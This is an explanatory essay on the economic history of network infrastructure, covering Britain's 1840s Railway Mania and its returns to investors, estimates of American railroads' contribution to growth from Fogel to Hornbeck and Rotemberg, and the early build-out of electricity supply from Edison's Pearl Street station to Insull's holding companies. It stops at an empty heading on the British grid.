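Authorisations peaked in 1846, spending in 1847 and openings in 1848. At the end of 1846 companies had permission for about 7,000 more miles than they had opened since the boom began. Parliament wanted them to build every line it approved, because it forced landowners to sell on the grounds that the lines would benefit the public. But only about 5,300 miles opened between 1844 and 1852, a little over half of the 9,768 that Parliament authorised from 1844 to 1848. Companies had abandoned or postponed the rest. Odlyzko puts the share built at about 60 percent, but he seems to include the 2,000 miles open before the boom.

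His estimates of the size of the boom differ more widely. In a talk, *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) put total investment at £200 million, or 40 percent of GDP. In *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, Odlyzko (2024) put it at 15 to 20 percent. Both percentages compare several years of investment with one year's GDP, so they depend on which years are included. The annual figures in the table add up to £158 million for 1845 to 1850, or 28 percent of an average year's GDP in that period. The three peak years total £107 million, or 18 percent, which would fit the lower range. The 40 percent figure looks too high because it requires more investment than the annual figures show and a GDP of £500 million, which is lower than in any of those years.

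Promoters of the new lines typically promised to build them for about £20,000 a mile and to earn £2,000 a mile each year, though many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. Odlyzko's estimates of costs and revenue, combined with his figures for working expenses, give a rough idea of how far the results fell short.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Hoped for | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
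| Construction cost | £20,000 | £20,000 | £30,000–£40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £3,000 | £1,000–£1,500 |
| Working expenses as a share of revenue | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Yearly profit | £1,200 | £1,800 | £500–£750 |
| Return on construction cost | 6% | 9% | 1.3%–2.5% |

No single error was responsible. A line that cost 50 percent more than estimated but earned the promised profit would still have returned 4 percent, more than government bonds paid.

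The East Anglian Railway, formed from three lines that Parliament approved in 1845, was an extreme case. Because the land was flat and cheap, its promoters planned to build 87 miles at £8,786 a mile. They expected revenue of £1,070 a mile. The company built 68 miles at £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 its revenue was still only £687 a mile.

Experience did not make railways cheaper to build, although engineers had promised that it would. Odlyzko puts the average construction cost at £35,700 a mile in 1844, for a network of 2,240 miles, and £35,200 in 1850, for 6,621 miles. Land was expensive in Britain, and engineers built for high speeds and avoided level crossings.

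Average revenue per mile fell as the network grew, but the size of the fall is less clear. Odlyzko's 2012 paper gives a drop from £3,280 in 1844 to £2,080 in 1850, while his 2010 manuscript gives a drop from £2,328 to £1,918. The smaller drop is more plausible because the whole industry took in only about £5 million in 1844, which is well under £3,000 a mile.

Railway shares lost almost two-thirds of their value between summer 1845 and the end of 1849, falling from 167.9 to 60.5 on the index that Odlyzko uses. Charlotte Brontë, who lost much of her savings in a Yorkshire line, wrote that many other people had been left almost without their daily bread.

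### What investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 investors had enough information to see that the boom would end badly. By then Parliament had approved enough lines for a network of about 10,000 miles. To earn the hoped-for £3,000 a mile each year, that network would have needed annual revenue of £30 million, but railways took in only £6.1 million in 1845. Odlyzko estimates that share prices implied revenue of £30 million to £50 million by 1850, or 6 to 10 percent of GDP. Actual revenue that year was £12.7 million.

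Lardner showed in a widely read survey of October 1846 that the industry would make meagre profits. The companies' official forecasts were also modest, implying average profits of about 7 percent of capital. Investors dismissed these forecasts as too cautious because they wrongly believed that traffic on the lines of the 1830s had far exceeded its forecasts. *The Times* and *The Economist*, the best-known critics of the boom, mainly warned that Britain could not afford to build so many railways at once, and most sceptics still expected the finished lines to be profitable.

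Campbell partly defends the investors. He collected weekly share prices from 1843 to 1850 for established railways and for 22 other large companies, including banks, insurers, canals and docks. For each of 417 weeks, he compared the two groups' dividend yields (the yearly dividend divided by the share price), allowing for each company's size and risk. A low yield means the share is expensive relative to its dividend, which is reasonable if buyers expect the dividend to grow.

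On this measure, railway shares were significantly more expensive than other shares in 80 of the 417 weeks. When Campbell allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, the number fell to zero. When he allowed for six years of growth, it rose to 41. He concludes that investors valued railways consistently with other companies but could see only about two years ahead. An earlier version of the study, *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (2010), went further and denied that a bubble in the economist's sense had caused the rise and fall.

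Campbell also thinks that the long-term decline was hard to foresee. Newspapers first reported the potato blight in September 1845, and the number of new schemes became clear only near the November deadline, around the time prices crashed. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested another explanation, that investors demanded higher returns as widespread adoption of railways became more likely. They found little support for it.

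The test is more convincing for old lines than for new ones. A railway authorised in 1846 would usually take several years to open, so two years of foresight was not enough to value it. New companies paid no dividends, so Campbell had to use a cruder measure, comparing their share prices with the capital paid in. He found that their shares were cheaper on this measure than those of established lines that paid dividends. Investors evidently valued the new companies less, but could still have paid too much for them.

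Dividends also overstated profits. Many companies seem to have counted revenue from a new branch as soon as part of it opened, but paid no dividend on the branch's shares until all of it was open. Until then, the extra revenue raised dividends on the older shares. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, went further and falsified accounts, as shareholders learned in 1849. Odlyzko does not think fraud caused the losses, because honest companies had also built lines that cost too much and earned too little.

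The two accounts are compatible. An investor could judge an existing line well by looking two years ahead and still help to pay for a network that, as a whole, could not earn a good return. Odlyzko has the stronger case on the new lines, where most of the money went. His comparison required only the industry's revenue, the mileage approved and a rough idea of national income.

### When passengers, freight and towns benefited

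Travellers gained as soon as a line opened, because trains were two or three times as fast as coaches and usually cheaper. Freight moved to rail more slowly, since canals could compete with railways when speed did not matter. British railways earned £3.1 million from passengers and £1.4 million from goods in 1843. Goods revenue overtook passenger revenue only in 1852, and by 1860 it had reached £14.2 million.

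The value of faster travel kept growing into the twentieth century. Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, studied train speeds in England and Wales from 1843 to 1912. He estimated that by 1912 the time railways saved was worth over 10 percent of national income, or 14 percent including savings on fares. These figures are social savings, the extra cost of making the same journeys by the next best means. Without railways, many people would have stayed at home, so Leunig's estimate of what travellers gained is lower, at 6 percent of national income.

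The time savings were small in the early years. In a working-paper version of the study, Leunig (2005) also cut an earlier estimate of passenger savings by two-thirds, partly because third-class passengers would otherwise have walked and so saved no coach fare. The largest benefits came when railways made travel affordable for people who had rarely travelled before. By 1912 the time savings were worth three times as much as the savings on fares.

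Leunig attributes about a sixth of British productivity growth in this period to railways. Crafts estimates that their contribution was largest between 1850 and 1870, well before the savings in Leunig's study peaked. Part of the difference may be that time saved on a leisure trip is a real benefit but adds nothing to measured output.

A town could benefit only after a line reached it, and the network took decades to spread. Britain had about 6,600 miles of railway in 1850, a third of the roughly 20,000 it had in 1914. England and Scotland had no rail link in 1843 and three by 1850. In the 1830s many landowners feared that railways would lower the value of their property, but by the mid-1840s almost all expected them to raise it. Towns often greeted their first train with parades and fireworks. These reactions show that people wanted railways, but a measured rise in jobs or population would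 be stronger evidence of an economic effect.

### Poor returns and a useful network

In 1850 ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83 percent, while railway bonds and preference shares, whose owners had first claim on profits, paid about 5 percent. The average across all of these, weighted by the amounts invested, was about 3 percent, roughly what government bonds paid. Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of the money they put into the boom. However, hardly any lines went bankrupt, and almost all stayed in service. He thinks the benefits to users probably outweighed the losses to shareholders. The economist Mark Casson, in work that Campbell cites, argues that many of the lines duplicated one another, so the same benefits might have cost less.

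Britain probably got the benefits of railways sooner because investors were too optimistic. The railway engineer Francis Whishaw wrote in 1840 that he had often heard people say that, with honest cost estimates, less than a tenth of the existing network would have been built. Lewis and Offer (2021), in *Railways as Patient Capital*, argue that interest rates limit how long private investors can wait to break even, and that business alone cannot fund projects that take longer. British railways look like an exception because many of their investors expected to break even much sooner than they did. A line that returns 10 percent a year recovers its cost in 10 years, but at 2 percent it would take 50.

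A shortage of finance did little to delay lines that companies had already started. Investment peaked in 1847, the year of a severe financial panic. Confidence mattered more for new projects, and Parliament authorised only 49 miles of line in 1838 and 8 in 1850, after share prices had fallen.

Local demand for railways remained strong after the Mania, but investors no longer wanted ordinary shares. In the 1860s, building contractors and financiers instead raised money through bonds, preference shares and more obscure arrangements that hid how much the companies owed, as Odlyzko describes. Financial crashes followed in 1866 and 1867. The network grew from about 10,000 miles in 1860 to 15,000 in 1870, and this increase was half of all the mileage Britain added between 1860 and 1914.

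## American railroads: finance, a joined network and the dispute over their effect

Britain's railways mostly connected towns that already had trade, while many American lines crossed country with few farms and no large towns. Their builders therefore needed money years before there was any traffic to repay it. The American lines did not work as a single system until the 1880s. Economists still disagree about how much railroads added to the American economy, with estimates for 1890 ranging from under 3 percent of national output to more than a quarter.

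### Building ahead of traffic

States and cities helped finance early railroads. Maryland and Baltimore bought shares in the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, and other states borrowed money to build lines or lent companies their credit. Several states stopped paying their debts in the early 1840s, and many states later wrote limits on such aid into their constitutions. Counties and towns continued to provide aid because a town bypassed by the railroad could lose its trade.

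The federal government had little cash but a lot of land. Between 1850 and 1871 it granted railroads roughly 130 million acres, usually in alternate squares along the route. The land was worth little until trains ran, but a company could borrow against it and later sell it to settlers, whose crops would become freight. The companies that built the first line to the Pacific also received loans of government bonds, worth $16,000 to $48,000 per mile.

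American railroads sold many of their bonds abroad, mainly in Britain, and British ironmasters sometimes accepted bonds as payment for rails. The railroads owed interest on these bonds even when traffic was low, and a court could take control of a company that missed a payment. By contrast, shareholders who had invested in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s received smaller dividends when revenue was disappointing, and the companies survived.

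Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker, agreed to sell the bonds of the Northern Pacific, a line planned from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, but too few investors bought them. His bank lent the railroad money it could not recover, and closed in September 1873. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). Cooke's failure was probably the trigger rather than the whole cause, since a financial crisis had begun in Vienna that May and many lines were already earning too little to cover their interest.

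Bankrupt railroads generally kept their trains running, but new construction slowed. The Northern Pacific reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, in 1873 and did not complete its line to the west until 1883. A shortage of finance clearly delayed it, but how much the delay cost the economy is harder to judge, because few people yet lived along the route.

### From separate lines to a network

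American railroads added 26,000 miles of track between 1839 and 1859, according to *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962). A loaded car could not run on all of this track. Most northern companies laid their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart and most southern ones 5 feet apart, so workers had to unload the cars or change their wheels at the boundary. Southern railroads removed most of this difference over two days in 1886, when crews moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track.

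Rivers also left gaps in the network. For almost three years after the line to the Pacific opened in 1869, passengers and freight crossed the Missouri at Omaha by ferry, or over the ice in winter. St. Louis had no railroad bridge over the Mississippi until 1874.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) assumes that moving a ton of goods into or out of a railroad car cost 50 cents and that carrying it a mile by rail cost 0.63 cents. At these rates, one transfer at a break in the network cost roughly as much as carrying the goods 79 miles by rail.

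Even where their rails met, companies had to learn to work together. They ran their trains by dozens of local times until November 1883, when they adopted standard time zones. For a car to travel over another company's line, the two companies had to agree on who would pay for its use and repair, and clerks had to track its location. Grain had been handled in sacks until elevators made it possible to lift it loose into tall bins and pour it into cars or ships. Because the elevators mixed many farmers' grain, merchants needed an agreed system of grades.

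Railroads also needed a new kind of management. Trains ran in both directions on single tracks, often far from the owners. After a fatal head-on collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts gave salaried managers fixed areas of responsibility, and larger companies later developed the idea. Hornbeck and Rotemberg leave the benefits of better management out of their estimates.

### Fogel's social savings

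In the 1950s many historians thought the railroad was indispensable to American growth. Fogel objected that their evidence showed only that railroads and the economy had grown together. The canals' loss of traffic to the railroads did not prove much either. If a Chicago merchant made nine cents on each bushel of wheat and the railroad cut his shipping cost by two cents, his profit would rise by 22 percent and he would abandon the canal at once. But if every wheat shipper did the same, the country would save $3.3 million a year, a trivial part of a $12 billion economy.

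Fogel therefore calculated the social saving from railroads:

social saving = (unit cost without railroads − unit cost with railroads) × quantity shipped

He began with the wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the main midwestern markets to the East and South in 1890. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving from using trains would have been more than a third of national output, because transport cost about 25 cents per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile) by wagon and less than 1 cent by train. But all the midwestern market cities were on navigable water, and boat rates per ton-mile were lower than train rates.

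| Shipments in 1890 | Million tons | Actual distance and rate | Actual cost | Distance and rate by water | Cost by water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 12.75 | 1,044 miles at 0.434 cents | $58 million | 1,574 miles at 0.139 cents | $28 million |
| Meat and livestock | 3.0 | 926 miles at 1.07 cents | $30 million | 1,574 miles at 0.45 cents | $21 million |

Using boats would have saved the country $38 million in freight charges. Merchants preferred trains because water transport had other costs, which Fogel estimated separately. He used insurance premiums to estimate the value of lost cargo at $6 million. Moving goods between vessels, such as from lake steamers to canal barges, added $16 million.

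Fogel estimated the cost of slow boats and frozen canals, which had seemed impossible to measure, by calculating how much extra stock eastern merchants would have needed without railroads. He allowed one month's supply for slower travel and five months' for the winter closure, together worth about $297 million. Holding these goods would have cost $18 million a year in interest at 6 percent and $30 million in storage. The one-month allowance overstated the railroads' advantage, since he thought trains were less than a week faster.

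These additions turn the $38 million loss into a saving of $32 million. That figure still leaves out the cost of hauling goods by wagon to towns away from the water and the spending on waterways that boat charges did not cover. His 1964 book put the final saving at $73 million, or 0.6 percent of national output, which implies about $41 million for those two costs.

Railroads mattered more for getting crops from the farm to the first market. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013) describes how Fogel estimated this part. He assumed that without railroads, farming would stop on land more than 40 miles from navigable water, losing $154 million a year in rent. On land closer to water, longer wagon journeys would have cost up to $94 million. Adding this $248 million to the $73 million gives $321 million, or 2.7 percent of national output. New canals could have prevented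 30 percent of the farm-to-market loss.

In a review of Fogel's book, the economic historian Lance Davis put the result as a three-month delay in reaching the income of January 1890. That looks too short, because national income was growing by about 4.6 percent a year on Fogel's figures. At that rate, making up 2.7 percent would have taken about seven months, and longer for income per person. Davis also notes that Fogel proposed a mathematical programme to find the cheapest routes but never solved it, and used his own judgment of the answer instead.

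Fogel meant 2.7 percent as an upper limit, because without railroads people would have shipped less and grown more food near the cities. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, shows that if buyers keep spending the same total, their true gain is only 69 percent of the social saving when a new technology halves a price, and 26 percent when the price falls tenfold.

In his 1964 book, Fogel also tested the claim that building railroads had created American industry by using so much iron and lumber. According to Davis, Fogel found that railroads accounted for 17 percent of the change in iron output and less than 3 percent of the change in manufacturing as a whole.

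### Market access

A railroad in one county can help or harm counties hundreds of miles away, which makes it misleading to compare places that had a line with places that did not. Donaldson and Hornbeck deal with this by measuring each county's market access, or how cheaply it could trade with all the others:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population × trade cost^−θ)

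Trade cost here is 1 plus the freight charge as a share of the goods' price, and θ measures how strongly trade falls as costs rise. With the values that Hornbeck and Rotemberg later used, a city of 100,000 people 100 miles away adds about 88,000 to a county's market access if goods travel by rail, with a transfer at each end, but only 24,000 if they travel by wagon.

Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railroads and waterways, found the cheapest route between every pair of counties, and compared changes in each county's market access with changes in the price of its farmland from 1870 to 1890. A 1 percent rise in market access was associated with a 1.1 percent rise in land values. Companies may have built lines where they already expected growth, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only changes in access to distant markets, which a county's own line did little to affect, and found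 largely the same result.

They then removed every railroad from the 1890 map. Farmland would have lost 63.5 percent of its value in the 2013 version and 60 percent in the version published in 2016. All American farmland yielded about 5.35 percent of national output a year, so the annual loss came to 3.4 percent of output in the first version and 3.2 percent in the second. New canals would have prevented only 13 percent of the loss, less than half the share Fogel had estimated for trade between farms and markets.

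Donaldson and Hornbeck's result is close to Fogel's partly because both studies concentrate on agriculture. Losing all farmland would have reduced output by 5.35 percent, so Donaldson and Hornbeck's method could not have produced a larger figure. They acknowledge that this method leaves out gains to consumers and other industries.

### Underused inputs and the size of the population

Hornbeck and Rotemberg turned to manufacturing, using census figures for 1,802 counties in 1860, 1870 and 1880. Manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret this gap as a sign that factories were too small, because owners could not borrow enough or charged prices well above cost. If so, another 80 cents of inputs would have produced another dollar of goods, and anything that led factories to expand would have created a surplus,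 even if nobody learned to make goods more efficiently.

Railroads seem to have increased manufacturing surplus. A county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than its neighbours' saw its surplus grow by about 20 percent more. Almost all of this gain came from using more inputs, and total factor productivity hardly changed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg call the surplus "productivity", which can be confused with the usual meaning of the term.

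Extending the analysis from counties to the nation required an estimate of how much smaller the whole economy would have been without railroads. That depends mainly on how large the population would have been.

| Assumption about 1890 without railroads | Change in population | Fall in national surplus, as a share of GDP | Change in workers' living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People leave or stay away until living standards recover | −66% | 26.7% | none |
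| Migration responds as it did within the United States | −51% | 20% | −13% |
| No foreign-born residents or white American-born children of foreign-born parents | −33% | 14% | −22% |
| Population stays the same | none | 5.5% | −33% |

The headline loss of 27 percent comes from the first row. The estimate was 25 percent in an earlier version of the study, which the Becker Friedman Institute summarised. A simple calculation reproduces most of the 27 percent. In the model, inputs fall by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. The average gap between what inputs added to output and what they cost was 0.132 of sales, and total sales were 1.6 times GDP because firms also sell to one another. Multiplying these three numbers gives a fall of 0.234 in logarithms, or about 21 percent. The rest of the loss comes from inputs moving to counties where the gap was smaller.

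Most of the increase from 3 to 27 percent therefore depends on two assumptions together. The first is that additional inputs were worth much more than they cost, and the second is that without railroads the country would have had far fewer people. The extra loss is zero if inputs were worth only what they cost, and 5.5 percent if they were worth more but the population is held fixed.

The fixed-population figure is the better comparison with Fogel's. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add his 2.7 percent to it because their figure leaves out the direct cost of worse transport, and the total of 8.2 percent is about three times his estimate. Workers lose far more than 8 percent in the model. Their living standards fall by a third, as people crowd into places near water and goods become more expensive. The 27 percent case assumes that workers lose nothing, because enough of them live in other countries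 instead.

The true population response was probably between the extremes, as the researchers say. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because they had no detailed figures for farm inputs and assumed that farms had the same gap as factories in their county. If only manufacturing had a gap, the 27 percent estimate falls to 16.5 percent. Their published margin of error, 24.7 to 26.9 percent, covers chance variation in the census data but not these assumptions.

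### What the railroads' owners received

By 1890 the American network had cost about $8 billion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that it earned its owners and lenders $285 million that year, a return of 3.5 percent. Adding $414 million for higher farmland values and $3.2 billion for the larger national surplus raises the return to society to 48 percent. The railroads received 7 percent of that total return. The earlier version of the study gave a return to society of 43 percent and a railroad share of 8 percent.

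These figures also depend on what is assumed about population. Using the 5.5 percent loss instead of the 27 percent one, and keeping the other amounts the same, gives a return to society of about 17 percent, of which the railroads kept about a fifth. This calculation is rough because land values would also change. On either assumption, the public gained several times as much as the investors.

Private investors will then build too little, as Parman (2018), in *American Economic History, Fall 2018*, shows with a standard diagram. They stop when another mile would no longer pay for itself, even though its benefits to the public might still exceed its cost. Land grants reduced this shortfall by giving railroads part of the rise in land values. Over-optimistic investors also reduced it, at their own expense.

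The lines built in the 1880s were worth much less per mile than the earlier ones, so a 48 percent average return does not show that every line deserved a subsidy. Track mileage grew from about 93,000 in 1880 to more than 160,000 in 1890, which means that about two-fifths of the 1890 network was built in that decade. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, stopping construction in 1880 would have lowered the national surplus in 1890 by only 2.6 percent of GDP, a tenth of the loss from having no railroads at all.

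### When the effects came

None of these national estimates measures a delay. Fogel calculated the saving for 1890 alone. He argued that it had been smaller in earlier decades, because locomotives were less powerful and separate lines had not yet joined up. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Some of that growth reflects the time needed to build the lines.

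Hornbeck and Rotemberg come closer to dating the benefit by estimating how much worse off the country would have been in 1890 with an older network. The loss is 22.3 percent with only the railroads of 1850, 15.6 percent with those of 1860 and 9.9 percent with those of 1870. On this measure, the lines open by 1860 supplied about two-fifths of the eventual benefit. But the estimates place old routes in the economy of 1890 and use the same low freight rate for all of them. The average rate was about 2.6 cents per ton-mile in 1859 and 0.9 cents in 1890, so the early lines were less useful in their own time than the estimates imply.

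Local evidence suggests that the effects came soon after a line opened. In the Midwest, railroads account for at least a quarter of the increase in cultivable land between 1850 and 1860, and possibly two-thirds or more, according to *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012). Manufacturing employment also responded fairly quickly to better market access. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that about three-quarters of the twenty-year change came in the first ten years.

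Some industries needed another invention before they could benefit much from railroads. Between 1860 and 1880, better market access had little effect on food manufacturing, most of which was still local. Refrigerated railroad cars, which let meatpackers sell fresh meat in distant cities, came into wide use only in the 1880s.

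## Building the electricity supply, from city power stations to farms

Electricity companies, like railways, had to build a network before they could sell anything. Unlike railways, they also needed enough machinery for the busiest hour of the year, even if much of it stood idle the rest of the time, because electricity was too expensive to store. Thomas Edison opened his first permanent power station in New York in 1882. By 1930 about 85 percent of non-farm homes in America had electricity, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017).

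### Edison's promise and the Pearl Street station

In September 1878 Edison told a reporter that he had found a way to divide electric light among many small lamps. The arc lamps of the time were far too bright for a living room, and one generator could feed only about ten of them. Edison said he could run thousands of lamps from one machine and light all of lower Manhattan with a 500-horsepower engine, and that the public would learn the details within weeks. He said the same wires would also supply power for elevators and sewing machines, as well as heat for cooking. According to *Edison's Newest Marvel* in the New York Sun, his light would cost 12 to 15 cents where gas cost $2.50 to $3.

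The lamp behind this announcement burned out after an hour or two, according to Time's *The great man regards his most famous invention*. Edison had a practical lamp by October 1879, but he also needed generators, meters, fuses and underground cables, and hardly anybody made them. He complained that "capital is timid" and paid for factories himself. American Heritage's *Pearl Street Main Street* reports that by the summer of 1880 his lamp works employed 133 men and made a thousand lamps a day, which piled up because nobody could use them yet.

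Edison's staff surveyed the district around Wall Street that he planned to serve and found about 18,000 gas jets, 90 elevators and 80 sewing machines. They also noted how demand differed between day and night, according to the biography *Thomas Alva Edison*. In January 1882 the Edison Electric Light Co estimated that a station serving one square mile and 33,000 lamps would cost $434,500 to build and $97,300 a year to run. It expected receipts of $445,500 a year, which after running costs would return 80 percent of the building cost annually.

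The station that was built, on Pearl Street, was smaller and more expensive. Crews started digging up the streets in September 1881, stopped when the ground froze, and eventually laid about 80,000 feet of cable. The buildings, machinery and cables cost about $300,000, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a scholarly edition of Edison's records. Interest, patent fees and other charges brought the total to more than $500,000. The station could light 7,200 lamps, so the $300,000 alone comes to about $42 a lamp, compared with $13 in the January estimate. The lamps in the estimate may have been dimmer, which would explain some of the difference.

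Edison switched on the current at Pearl Street on 4 September 1882. Only a third of the district was ready, partly because the fire insurers had only one expert to inspect the wiring. About 85 customers had 400 lamps between them that day, according to *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* (Sulzberger, 2010). The company charged nothing for electricity until early 1883. Within a year of opening, the station had 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps.

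The light therefore came four years after Edison's announcement, and to a small part of the area he had named. Most of that time went into inventing the equipment, making it and laying the cables. A lack of customers was not the obstacle, since the number of lamps grew 25-fold in a year.

### Why direct current needed a station nearby

Pearl Street supplied direct current, which flows steadily in one direction, at 110 volts. Two formulas explain why it could not serve customers far away:

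power delivered = voltage × current

power lost as heat in the wire = current² × resistance of the wire

Sending 100 kilowatts at 110 volts takes a current of about 909 amperes, which wastes a lot of power unless the wire is very thick. Doubling a wire's length doubles its resistance, so keeping the loss unchanged requires doubling its cross-sectional area too. A line twice as long therefore needs four times as much copper, and a line ten times as long needs a hundred times as much. Copper cables were already the most expensive part of the Pearl Street system.

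Edison soon reduced the problem with a three-wire design that put 220 volts between the outer wires. Doubling the voltage halves the current, so each wire needs only a quarter of the cross-section for the same loss. Three such wires contain 37.5 percent as much copper as the original two. But with the same amount of copper, a line could be only about 1.6 times as long.

Much higher voltages would have solved the problem, but they were dangerous indoors and would have destroyed the lamps. The transformer allowed a high voltage on the line and a low one in the house. It has two coils around an iron core. A changing current in the first coil produces a voltage in the second, proportional to the number of turns in the second coil. The transformer works only with alternating current, which keeps reversing direction. At 11,000 volts, delivering 100 kilowatts takes a current of only 9 amperes, and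 the loss in a given wire is 10,000 times smaller than at 110 volts.

A power station could now stand beside a river or a coal dock and serve customers many miles away. The financiers behind the Niagara Falls Power Company chose electricity before anyone had shown that it could travel such distances reliably. Westinghouse, an electrical equipment manufacturer, demonstrated this in California by 1893. By 1904 the Niagara company had 110,000 horsepower of capacity and was supplying Buffalo, about twenty miles away, according to *Steam Revolution*, a history of the turbine.

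From the 1890s, electricity companies could keep their direct-current networks by installing rotary converters, which turned alternating current from a distant station into direct current for the old cables. New York's power company supplied direct current until 2007. The old networks did little to delay large stations because the two systems could work together, much as water and steam power did in Scottish mills that added a steam engine.

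### Bigger machines

Alternating current let one station serve a whole city, but piston engines were poorly suited to driving its generators. A piston stops and reverses with every stroke, which limits its speed, so a very powerful engine has to be enormous. In 1903 a company that supplied part of London needed 49 engines in three stations to produce 9 megawatts. New York's transit companies installed some of the largest piston engines ever built, each weighing 720 tons with its generator.

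In a steam turbine, steam flows past blades and spins a shaft continuously. In the 1880s, the British engineer Charles Parsons designed one that passed the steam through a series of rotors. Each rotor took only part of the steam's energy, so the shaft could turn at a manageable speed. Early turbines used more steam than good piston engines, and Parsons sold them mainly to shipbuilders, who wanted to save space. Power companies began buying them in the 1890s as the turbines became more efficient.

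| Machine | Power of each unit |
|---|---|
| Pearl Street generator, 1882 | about 130 horsepower |
| Piston engines in the London stations, 1903 | about 250 horsepower |
| Largest piston engines in New York, 1901–1904 | 12,000 horsepower |
| New York transit turbines, 1915 | 40,000 horsepower |

By the 1920s, forty years after Pearl Street, large turbines used half as much coal per unit of power as the best piston engines. Because the supply technology was still improving so much, a factory owner who kept a private steam plant in 1900 was not necessarily slow to modernise.

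### Load factor

In 1883 Pearl Street had about 10,000 lamps on a system built to light 7,200 at once. That could work because customers did not all switch on their lamps at the same time. Even so, most of them wanted light in the same few hours of the evening, and expensive machinery did little for the rest of the day. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

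Suppose a company has to meet a peak of 1,000 kilowatts. Its plant and lines cost $400 per kilowatt. Interest at 6 percent and depreciation at 4 percent therefore come to $40 per kilowatt a year. Coal and other running costs add 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Customers use their lamps at full demand for four hours a day. In two further cases, factories also run 500 kilowatts of motors for eight hours a day.

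| Customers | Peak demand | Sales per day | Load factor | Fixed cost per kWh | Total cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps only | 1,000 kW | 4,000 kWh | 17% | 2.7 cents | 3.7 cents |
| Lamps, and motors that stop before dusk | 1,000 kW | 8,000 kWh | 33% | 1.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Lamps, and motors still running at dusk | 1,500 kW | 8,000 kWh | 22% | 2.1 cents | 3.1 cents |

Motors that stop before dusk double the company's sales without any new machinery. The company can therefore profit by selling to the factories at 2 cents a kilowatt-hour, although its average cost is 2.4 cents, because the running cost is only 1 cent. The surplus is enough to cut the price of lighting from 3.7 to 2.7 cents. If the factories keep working after dark, as they would on a December afternoon, the company needs 50% more machinery and most of the gain disappears.

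Cheap daytime rates also helped to win over factory owners whose money was already sunk in steam engines.

### Insull, state regulation and the holding companies

Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, became president of the Chicago Edison company in 1892. It was one of many small suppliers in the city, and hotels, department stores and factories commonly generated their own electricity. Insull bought competitors and looked for customers who used most of their electricity at different times from his lighting customers.

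On a visit to England in 1894, Insull learned about a meter, designed by Arthur Wright of Brighton, that recorded each customer's highest demand as well as total use. A company could use it to charge customers for their share of the plant and then sell them additional electricity cheaply. Insull offered especially low rates to streetcar and elevated railway companies, which needed power all day. In 1903 he opened a station with a 5,000-kilowatt turbine, far larger than any its manufacturer, General Electric, had built before. More customers justified larger turbines, which made it possible to cut prices and attract still more customers.

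This strategy worked best for a company with no local rivals, because two companies on the same street would each need cables and plant for the evening peak. But city councils often gave franchises to several companies, and a council could threaten to let in another. In 1898 Insull proposed that states regulate electricity prices and protect suppliers from competition. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions with authority over electricity companies in 1907, and most states had one by the mid-1920s, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013).

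A protected territory also made lending safer. If lenders charged the lamps-only company in the example 8 percent interest instead of 6, its fixed cost would rise by a fifth and its electricity would cost 4.3 cents instead of 3.7. David and Wright argue that escaping control by town governments helped American utilities build regional networks and raise capital. The evidence that commissions made electricity cheaper is weaker. In a 1962 study, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and found little sign that regulation had reduced rates.

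Electricity prices fell substantially relative to other prices after 1914–17, and central stations overtook factories' private plants in generating capacity. David and Wright connect these changes with the faster spread of electric power in factories during the 1920s. Larger stations and longer lines explain some of the price fall. Wartime inflation probably contributed too, because other prices rose quickly while electricity rates changed little.

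Much of the money for expansion came through holding companies, which owned shares in many local suppliers. Insull founded one, Middle West Utilities, in 1912. A holding company could supply small towns with engineers and capital that they could not have found alone. It could also control a lot of property with little money of its own. In the invented example below, a local supplier raised $100 million of capital, with $60 million from bonds paying 5 percent, $20 million from preference shares paying 6 percent and $20 million from ordinary shares. A holding company buys all the ordinary shares, using $12 million borrowed at 6 percent and $8 million from its own shareholders.

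| $ million a year | Good year | Supplier's earnings fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's earnings | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Supplier's interest and preference dividends | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Left for the holding company | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| Holding company's interest | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Left for the holding company's shareholders | 2.08 | −0.02 |

In the good year these shareholders earn 26 percent on their $8 million. If the supplier's earnings fall 30 percent, the holding company cannot pay its interest, although the supplier can still pay its own. Real groups often had several layers of holding companies, which magnified the effect.

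By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. Middle West Utilities collapsed in April of that year, ruining many small investors, but the power stations kept running, as Britain's railways had after the Mania. Insull left for Europe and later stood trial for fraud, but the jury acquitted him. A federal law of 1935 broke up most of the large groups.

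### The British grid

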